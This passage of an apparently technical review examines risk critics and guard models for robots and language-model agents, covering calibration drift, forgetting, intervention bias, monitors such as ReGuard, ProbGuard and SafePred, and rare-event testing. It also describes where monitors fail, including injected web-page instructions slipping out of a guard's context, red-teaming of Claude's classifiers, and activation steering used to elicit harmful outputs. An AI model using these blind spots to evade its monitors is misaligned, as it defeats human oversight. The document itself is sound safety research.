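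A larger change, from simulation to a real robot, made the predictions much less reliable. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on OpenVLA's simulated runs and applied it to the same model's runs on the real WidowX arm. The AUC was 53.7 and the Brier score was 0.413. Forecasting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25, so many of the predictions must have been both confident and wrong. A predictor trained on other tasks with the real arm had an AUC of 73.0 and a Brier score of 0.192.

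Ranking seems to survive smaller changes fairly well. *ActProbe*'s network predicted failures on unseen real picking tasks, and it led other detectors by 9% in early-warning AUC on unseen tasks. A critic used only to decide which runs a person should look at first may therefore stay useful for some time after its percentages become unreliable.

### When old failures leave the training data

An agent that learns to avoid catastrophes also stops producing examples of them. Many training programs keep only recent transitions, so the old failures eventually disappear. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that keeping every transition doesn't solve the problem. If the program samples evenly from all past experience, the failures become a smaller and smaller share of each batch, and the network gradually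 loses what it learned from them.

In one demonstration, a game rewards the player more for standing higher on a hill, but the player falls off if it goes too far. DQN, the Atari system from earlier sections, quickly learned a good policy. With continued training, its policy degraded to always moving uphill, and it kept falling off from time to time. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, it eventually failed at a constant rate.

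Saunders and colleagues measured the effect in Pong with an agent that had already mastered the game. A blocker stopped its catastrophic actions, so they counted attempts:

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

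The probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but turning learning off did, so the cause was probably forgetting.

These experiments tracked agents' behaviour rather than risk scores, but a critic trained on the same kind of data has the same problem. Suppose it learns from the latest million transitions. If the agent fails once in 100,000 steps, the data contain about ten failures. If the agent improves to one failure in 10 million steps, the data contain no failures about 90% of the time. When there are none, an estimate of zero everywhere satisfies the fixed-point equation, and bootstrapping pulls the scores down towards it. The critic would block fewer and fewer actions until the agent failed again.

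### When alarms hide the outcome

If an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have failed. Suppose 1,000 runs reach a situation with a true risk of 20%. The alarm stops 900 of them, and 20 of the other 100 fail. The estimated risk then depends on what the training program does with the stopped runs:

| Treatment of the 900 stopped runs | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Record them as safe | 2% |
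| Record them as failures | 92% |
| Leave them out | 20% if the alarm stopped runs at random, less if it stopped the most dangerous ones |

Another option is to bootstrap, using the critic's own score at the moment of the stop as the target. This adds no information about the stopped runs, so any error in that score remains.

Medical scores that prompt treatment have the same problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. A new score, fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, then underestimates the drug's danger. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors lose the warning.

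Liley and colleagues analysed what happens when developers repeat this. Each new score is a function of the last, $\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$. The function $h$ decreases, because a higher score prompts more intervention and so leads to fewer bad outcomes. Two things can happen:

- **The score can alternate.** Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody steps in and 1% if somebody does, and operators step in when the score is above 5%. A score of 20% brings them in, so the next score is 1%. They then stay away, and the one after that is 20% again.
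- **The score can settle.** Suppose operators intervene in proportion to the score, and each percentage point removes 4% of the original 20% risk. The score settles at 11.1%, because intervention at that level reduces the risk from 20% to 11.1%.

The settled score is perfectly calibrated as long as people keep responding to it in the same way, but it does not show what would happen if people did not respond to it. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better-fitting method can appear to perform worse after deployment, which might lead an organisation to reject an improvement.

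Good measured performance can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes prediction models that still separate good outcomes from bad after deployment, even though their use makes outcomes worse. This could happen if doctors withheld a treatment from patients with poor forecasts and those patients then died for lack of it. Similarly, an agent monitor would look more accurate than it is if its operators recorded every stopped run as a failure.

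### Restoring calibration

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on new outcomes from the current policy. Park, Greenewald and colleagues did this for process reward models by taking partial solutions from the language model in use, having it finish each one many times, and retraining the scorer's final layer on the resulting success rates. The new layer outputs several quantiles instead of one number, so a developer can use a cautious lower estimate of success. Temperature scaling, a standard method that stretches or shrinks all scores by one rule, was not adequate.

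Researchers can measure a critic's calibration on mathematics problems because wrong answers are plentiful and harmless. If a critic accurately gives each run in a group a 1% chance of failure, measuring the group's failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 9,900 runs, of which about 99 fail.

Bellman calibration can work with less data because it uses single steps. Van der Laan and Kallus tested it after a change in rewards. They trained a critic on 2,000 samples from the old conditions and recalibrated it with 100 samples from the new ones. This reduced the squared error by 37%, and the recalibrated critic beat the original in at least 97 of 100 repetitions. The test favoured the method because the new rewards were a simple rescaling of the old ones and the original scores still ranked the states well. Also, if only one transition in 1,000 led to a failure, a sample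 of 100 would usually contain none.

Keeping examples of past failures addresses forgetting. Lipton and colleagues trained a separate "fear" network to predict whether a catastrophe was near. They permanently stored the last few states before every catastrophe and drew half of each training batch from them. Agents penalised by this network stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs, but on one of three Atari games they lost about as many lives as before. Showing the ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often didn't help.

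The warning also has to come early enough to prevent the catastrophe. In the pole-balancing task, fear networks that reacted only in the last five moves before a fall were too late, so the researchers extended the range to 20 moves.

Such a network's output isn't a calibrated probability, because half of its training examples are dangerous. If dangerous states make up a share $\pi$ of ordinary operation, and the stored examples are otherwise representative, the correction is

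$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the network's output and $p$ is the calibrated probability. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, an output of 91% corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

If the environment hasn't changed, old transitions remain valid training data for a bootstrapped critic after a policy update, because the critic samples the next action from the current policy. Old episode outcomes lack this advantage because they describe the policy that produced them. But keeping old transitions makes the data more off-policy, which raises the danger of divergence.

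Stored examples can also contain mistakes. After the blocker failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

When an alarm stops a run, nobody sees how it would have ended, so some runs must be allowed to continue. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a "hold-out" group whose members never receive a score, an idea that *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) develops. Each new score is fitted only to cases from the hold-out group, taken from as late as possible before the update. The people in this group are at a disadvantage because nobody acts on their risk.

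An agent's operators could let a random share of the runs that raise alarms continue, and count how many fail. In the example with 900 stopped runs, suppose they had instead let a random 90 continue and 18 had failed. Each sampled run represents ten, which gives an estimate of 180 failures among the 900. Adding the 20 failures from the runs without alarms gives 200 in 1,000, the correct 20%. An estimate from a sample of this size would typically be off by about four percentage points.

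The random choice is essential, because operators who released only the runs that looked safe would underestimate the risk again. Releasing runs at random also means accepting 18 failures, which is reasonable in a simulator, in an isolated copy of the system, or where someone can undo the damage. Operators can't safely collect this evidence for alarms about irreversible harm in the real world, and the critic's highest scores remain the hardest to check.

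## Risk critics that guard language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing websites, running code, sending messages or steering a machine. It chooses each step based on a text record of what has happened so far. Developers often add a second model that scores the agent's steps and can block them. Some of these guards bootstrap, some learn from the final verdict on whole conversations, and some are general-purpose models prompted to forecast what will go wrong, so the same score means different things in different guards.

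### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues applied the discounted safety Bellman equation to language-model agents in a guard called ReGuard. ReGuard, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, reads a text description of the situation and scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with one of its own. The score is a margin of the kind used in reachability analysis, not a probability.

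A language model scores each possible next token by how strongly it favours that token. Pandya and colleagues trained these scores to be safety values instead. They applied the discount factor of 0.99 once per action rather than once per token, because the world changes only when the agent finishes an action. If they had discounted every token, a failure straight after a 500-token message would have kept less than 1% of its weight.

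In the driving test, a simulated car must pass two round obstacles and reach the far end of a road. At each step, the driver reads a description of the scene and picks a steering command. The table shows how well each guard drove by itself. The "privileged" guard used the same kind of training but received exact positions instead of text.

| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
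| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. Pandya and colleagues tested the monitor by letting each proposed action go ahead and then having ReGuard's fallback policy try to keep the car safe. The monitor had passed 99% of the actions after which the policy succeeded, but had flagged only 56% of those after which it failed (a true-negative rate of 0.56, since "positive" means safe here). They conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

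The error probably comes from the learned approximation rather than from discounting. The driving task used the reach-avoid form of the equation, and Hsu and colleagues proved that an exact solution of that form never marks an unworkable state as workable. Selection bias may be the cause, since the double Q-learning used here only partly removes it. Another possible cause is that the score describes the best possible driving, while the fallback policy drives less well. The monitor agreed closely with the privileged guard about whether a safe action existed at all, which fits the second explanation.

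A critic can easily get a high true-negative rate by flagging every action. GPT-5 scored 0.92, but it also flagged 98% of the actions after which its own fallback kept the car safe.

The clearest benefit of looking ahead was earlier warning. Pandya and colleagues trained a comparison guard from the same base model, but labelled an action unsafe only if it led to failure on the next step. They paired this guard with a fallback policy that had completed 81.9% of drives on its own. The pair did little to improve the success rate of the agents it guarded, because the alarm often came too late for the car to turn away. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three agents tested, although its training had involved only the smallest of them.

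Another test of ReGuard used a simulated web shop, where the agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. The margin was the budget minus the cart's total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o without extra training, while the untrained base model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much, but GPT-4o's result suggests that some tasks don't need a specially trained guard.

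### Bootstrapping on hidden states

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same equation to text generation. As a language model writes an answer, the paper's system, BRT-Align, predicts whether the finished answer will be offensive. The state is the language model's 20th-layer representation of the latest token. A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability $c$ that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is $0.5 - c$.

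Karnik and Bansal trained two versions of the critic. One uses the safety Bellman recursion, so the target for each token depends on the value at the next token. It doesn't take a maximum over actions, because it describes how the model normally writes, not how it could write at its safest. The other version uses the margin of the finished answer as the target for every token, so it doesn't bootstrap.

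| Result | Bootstrapped | Final label only |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged, Llama 2 7B | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Safe answers passed, Llama 2 7B | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Average position of the first correct alarm, across five models | token 7 to 12 | token 10 to 29 |

The bootstrapped critic warned earlier but raised more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, it would wrongly flag about 225 safe ones, compared with 144 for the other critic. Karnik and Bansal didn't compare the two at the same false-alarm rate, so the bootstrapped critic may have warned earlier partly because it raises alarms more readily.

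The scoring also favours the version without bootstrapping. It counts an answer as unsafe if the finished text is offensive, which is what that version learned to predict. The recursion instead learns to predict the worst moment along the way, so flagging an answer that looks offensive halfway through but is harmless as a whole counts as a false alarm.

BRT-Align can also steer the text. When the value falls below a threshold, the program tries small random changes to the internal representation and keeps the one with the highest value. With the bootstrapped critic, steering made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive answers inoffensive, depending on the language model. But the same classifier judged these answers and supplied the training margins, and steering made the answers less relevant to their prompts for every model. One steered answer was inoffensive but nonsensical, with a question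 about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

### A Markov chain of yes-or-no facts

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, goes back to using a table instead of a neural network. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of these facts is one state, and at least one state counts as unsafe.

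The program records runs of the agent and counts the moves between states. If $n(s,s')$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ is the number of moves out of $s$, and $k$ is the number of next states that the expert's rules allow, the estimated step probability is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s,s') + 1}{n(s) + k}$$

A standard program for analysing such chains then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. This amounts to solving the fixed-point equation, as least-squares TD does for a table. When the probability falls below a threshold, the guard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

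Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Guard | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

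The warned agent kept most of its usefulness. It completed about as many tasks as an agent stopped at a threshold of 0.3, and it had half as many unsafe runs.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the guard raised no false alarms, and its average warning time before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds across seven scenarios. At 0.7, one scenario's warning time rose to 38.7 seconds, but the guard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the longer warning isn't evidence of better prediction. The researchers describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but these tests didn't compare the stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

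The added 1 in the formula stops the program from treating an unseen move as impossible, but it can also greatly distort small risks. In the four-barrier plant, suppose the rules allow a direct jump from state 1 to the catastrophe, but the plant never makes one. With 900 recorded steps from state 1 and exact probabilities elsewhere, the added counts raise the estimated risk from 0.12% to about 0.25%. With only 30 recorded steps, they raise it to about 3.6%, thirty times the true figure. In Cheng and Weare's analysis, ordinary sampling avoids this kind of error.

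Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each household task. They calculated that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. Even that precision would be adequate only for common failures, such as the 40% of runs that were unsafe here.

### What deployed classifiers learn to predict

Classifiers on live traffic also score text token by token, but the published training methods don't bootstrap. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its model Claude for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which the classifier outputs a probability at every token and is trained on labels for whether the full text is harmful.

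Training begins by comparing each token's probability with that label. It gradually shifts to comparing the highest probability so far with the label, and uses only that comparison for the last quarter of training. This matches how the system works in use, where a single high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restart it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) add a linear probe whose score is a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations. Claude has already computed these activations, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. Its training label again applies to the whole exchange between the user and the model, and no training target depends on a later estimate.

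The probe's training differs from ordinary prediction in one important way. Let $z_t$ be its score at token $t$ before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Each token's error counts in proportion to

$$w_t \propto \exp(z_t/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is 1 in the main experiments. A token with a score of 5 therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of −5 in the same conversation.

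Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm during the shared opening to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues consider this wrong because the opening is harmless, so their weighting lets the probe score it as harmless with almost no penalty. For a risk critic, however, 50% would be correct, because half of the conversations that start this way end in harm. The weighting trains the probe to detect harm once it starts to appear rather than to forecast it.

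That suits text, because the system can cut off an answer after its first harmful sentence. It suits agents less well, because an agent can delete a database with one command, so a guard has to recognise the danger before the command runs.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. In a separate test, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

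These figures don't depend on the scores being calibrated. When comparing classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. This threshold depends only on how the scores rank conversations. It fixes how many harmless users the system interrupts but doesn't measure how much risk remains in the conversations it allows.

Google has developed similar probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs that score each token and combine the scores into a single number. The simplest takes the average, so the harmless tokens in a long text can outweigh a short harmful passage.

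### Forecasts from prompted models

A developer can also ask a capable language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. For each proposed action, the model describes the immediate effect on the screen and the likely long-term consequences, then lists the safety rules the action would break. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent has to propose another action and revise its plan.

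SafePred's main version prompts an existing model. A smaller version, with eight billion parameters, learned to imitate the forecasts of larger models, not to predict recorded failures. Neither version involves TD learning.

The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter malicious instructions, and WASP consists of web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard, judges the current step without forecasting.

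| Measure | No guard | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the safety rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

These are large gains, but they provide little evidence of long-range foresight. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the rules in 41 without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also followed the rules in all 44 but completed almost none of the tasks. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

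In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether the current action or a particular later one would be risky. They asked about up to six actions in digital office work, counting the current one, and up to three in household tasks. These predictors were also prompted models, with no TD training on failures, so the results don't show how well a bootstrapped critic would forecast the same risks.

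Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions when they had to look beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions were harmless.

Zhao and colleagues compared direct forecasts, in which a model judges a later action immediately, with step-by-step forecasts, in which it first predicts what happens in between. Neither method was always better. For the sixth action in office work, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall with step-by-step forecasts but detected fewer of the risks. An early mistake in a step-by-step forecast can affect everything after it, much as errors accumulate along a chain of bootstrapped estimates. But this model's direct forecasts also missed more risks at later steps, so accumulated errors can't be the only reason it missed them.

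They then gave forecasts to working agents. In one setting the agent could ask for a forecast, and in another every eligible action had to pass a check. The scores below are for office work, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Completion: no forecast | Completion: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
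| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Required checks made all four agents safer in office work. In household tasks, they raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. In office work, agents with required checks used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task as agents without forecasts.

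To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered it. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in office work:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast, required check | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Result of trying the action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |
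| Forecast inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |

With inverted forecasts, the check blocked actions that the model had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. This produced the highest safety score, probably because the agent got so little done that it had few chances to break a rule. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score. In the condition with irrelevant text, the check still used the original risk rating, so much of the safety gain seems to come from blocking and retrying, regardless of the explanation's content.

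Trying the action in an isolated copy gives accurate information about that one action. Some runs still broke rules later, so a correct check of the next step does not ensure that the rest of the run is safe.

### How language-model agents differ from robots

A robot's state can often be a short list of positions and speeds. A language-model agent's next action may depend on anything in a long text history, and each guard has to decide how much of it to keep:

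| Guard | What it sees | What defines harm |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | A text description of the scene or web page | A distance or a budget in a simulator |
| BRT-Align | The internal representation of one token | A classifier for offensive language |
| ProbGuard | A few yes-or-no facts | An expert's rule |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ probe | Claude's activations as it reads and writes | A label for the whole exchange, based on written rules |
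| SafePred | The current screen, the task, the plan and the last seven steps | Written rules, applied by a language model |

If a malicious web page gave the agent an instruction twenty steps ago, that instruction may no longer be in the input to SafePred's forecaster. If none of ProbGuard's yes-or-no facts distinguished this agent from an unaffected one, ProbGuard would put both in the same state. The Markov property would then fail, and the estimate would mix the two agents' risks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that ProbGuard's formal guarantees don't cover this error.

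Keeping the full history solves that problem, but then hardly any two long runs would share a state. Karnik and Bansal note that the exact state of a language model includes stored information about every earlier token, so it grows with the text. A table with a separate entry for each state therefore could not pool near misses from different runs. A neural network can still treat similar histories alike, but this brings back the risks of function approximation.

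Reading the state from text also makes training slower. Pandya and colleagues trained the privileged driving guard in one hour and ReGuard in 66 hours on the same type of graphics card, although each driving command was a single token. When an action is a long message and every token is a step, the chain of bootstrapped estimates becomes much longer, so small errors can accumulate over more steps.

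Harm by a language-model agent is also harder to define than a collision, because people disagree about whether an answer is offensive or an email discloses too much. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier doesn't cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Label errors are especially damaging when harm is rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful run but mislabels 1% of the harmless ones, the measured harm rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Bootstrapping would pass that error back to earlier states.

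The data-saving methods described earlier depend on starting many short runs from dangerous states, which is easy in a robot simulator. For a language-model agent, developers can sometimes copy a computer's state and try an action on the copy, as Zhao and colleagues did, but they can't restore a customer's patience or a live market. Pandya and colleagues list their method's need for simulators with reliable safety outcomes as a limitation. Their guard also learns only one fixed definition of failure.

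Finally, an agent that reads a guard's output may change its behaviour in response. ProbGuard learns its Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. If ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt and the agent then acts differently than it did in those runs, the risk estimate no longer applies. This can happen within a single task, in addition to the drift that follows an update to the agent.

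The effect of a warning also depends on who receives it. In another driving test, Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard write advice for a language model simulating a human driver. To test the wording alone, they told ReGuard which steering command was safe. With an ordinary driver, the advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

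A reassuring forecast can make an agent less careful. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and published a document without checking further. In some runs without a forecaster, agents looked for risks themselves. A critic trained only on runs without forecasts would miss any risk that reassuring forecasts add.

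## Checking a risk estimate when failures are too rare to count

A developer with a bootstrapped risk estimate may want to confirm it by running the system and seeing whether it fails. If the true failure probability is $u$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all end safely is $(1-u)^n$. That chance drops below 5% when

$$u > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, $n$ clean runs show only that the risk is below about $3/n$. To support a claim of less than one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 4.7 million.

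Even a system that meets the limit will often fail this test. If its true risk is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a failure. A system with a tenth of the allowed risk passes 74% of the time. The runs also have to resemble real use, and the system can't change in the meantime.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

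### Why a small residual proves little

It is much cheaper to check whether the estimates satisfy the fixed-point equation on recorded data, but wrong estimates can pass this check perfectly. Suppose the records of the four-barrier plant include many moves out of states 1 and 2 but none out of state 3. Let $x$ be the critic's estimate for state 3. The two equations that the records can test are then satisfied exactly by

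$$\hat u(1) = \frac{x}{91}, \qquad \hat u(2) = \frac{10x}{91}$$

Any value of $x$ fits the records with zero residual. The estimated risk in state 1 is zero when $x = 0$ and 1.1%, nine times the true figure, when $x = 1$.

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove that an estimate can have zero Bellman residual on the data and still be arbitrarily wrong whenever the data are missing a state-action pair that the policy can reach from the recorded pairs. Their smallest example has one recorded move between two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. Estimating $C$ for the first state and $C/\gamma$ for the second gives zero residual on that move, however large $C$ is.

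Even with complete data, small residuals don't guarantee accurate estimates, because errors in the same direction mostly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 1 have a residual of only 0.01. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the typical residual is about 1. Since the error is the discounted sum of later residuals, an average residual of 1 can accompany an average error anywhere from 0.5 to 100.

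Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, using critics that estimated a trained policy's total reward. One method minimised the squared residual directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, took its targets from a separate copy of the critic, as most risk critics do. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error given as a share of the average true value:

| Source of the data | Squared residual, direct method | Value error, direct method | Squared residual, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
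|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| A slightly noisy version | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| A very noisy version | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

On the noisiest data, the direct method's squared residual was about 7,000 times smaller, but its value error was six times larger. These environments had no randomness, so each TD error equaled the residual.

The residual still has some use, because among critics trained by the same algorithm and tested on the policy's own data, those with a lower residual tended to have a lower value error.

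### Steering tests towards likely failures

Importance sampling runs more tests where failure is likely and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in normal use, and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $y_i$ is 1 when run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

If the tester uses a dangerous starting state 100 times as often as it normally occurs, each failure from that state counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can reach every starting state from which the system can fail.

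Uesato and colleagues used a learned predictor $g(x)$ of the chance of failure to choose the starts. The finished agent failed too rarely to train such a predictor, so they trained it on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. They then drew starts in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{g(x)}$. The square root gives more tests to starts with a low predicted risk, where a failure would carry a large weight.

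They also used the predictor just to find failures, by drawing many possible starts and running the one with the highest score:

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the risk, driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

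The search figures are medians over five agents, with typical savings of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The risk figures are for an estimate that falls within a factor of three of the true risk 95% of the time. Savings for risk estimation were only 14-fold and 34-fold, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

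Multiplying all the predictor's scores by a constant doesn't change which starting situations the tester draws. A badly calibrated risk critic could therefore still guide a test like this if it ranks situations reasonably well, and the estimate would come from real outcomes.

The method breaks down when the predictor misses a type of failure. Suppose 0.1% of starts are of one kind, which fails 10% of the time, and another 1% are of a second kind, which fails 1% of the time. Each kind contributes 1 in 10,000 to the total risk of 2 in 10,000. The predictor scores the first kind correctly but gives the second a risk of one in a million and all other starts one in 100 million.

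A guided test of 1,000 runs would then produce about 74 failures of the first kind, but would have a 79% chance of producing none of the second. The estimate would usually be about half the true risk, yet it would look precise because it was based on so many failures. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure of the second kind would raise the estimate to more than two and a half times the true risk.

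Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, which makes such gaps less likely. They also suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But if the final agent fails in ways its earlier versions never did, and those failures are rare, neither helps much.

### Importance sampling for language models

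A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can steer the answers instead of the starting conditions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

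The estimates matched ordinary counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000. Such risks are common. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but when researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The estimated risk for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk for similar prompts. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk with the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. An ordinary rewording raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The reference counts used only 10,000 answers per prompt, so they can't confirm the lower figure. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on agents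 that take many steps.

Long outputs make these weights unstable because every token multiplies in another probability ratio. Many-step off-policy targets become noisy for the same reason. To limit this, Yang, Mittal and colleagues trained an altered copy of the model and limited how far it was altered when the weights became too uneven (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million in the group that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

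Yang and colleagues considered guiding the search with the probability of eventual failure after each token. An undiscounted risk critic estimates this probability, which obeys the same fixed-point equation. They decided against it because learning it from ordinary runs also requires failures, so it is itself a rare-event problem. Uesato and colleagues had avoided this problem by using failures from weaker agents.

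### Estimating from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center is looking for ways to estimate risk without finding any failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem low-probability estimation. Given a model and a precise description of its random inputs, the task is to estimate the chance of an output too rare to appear in a sample.

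The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. The tokens tested had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, established with 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

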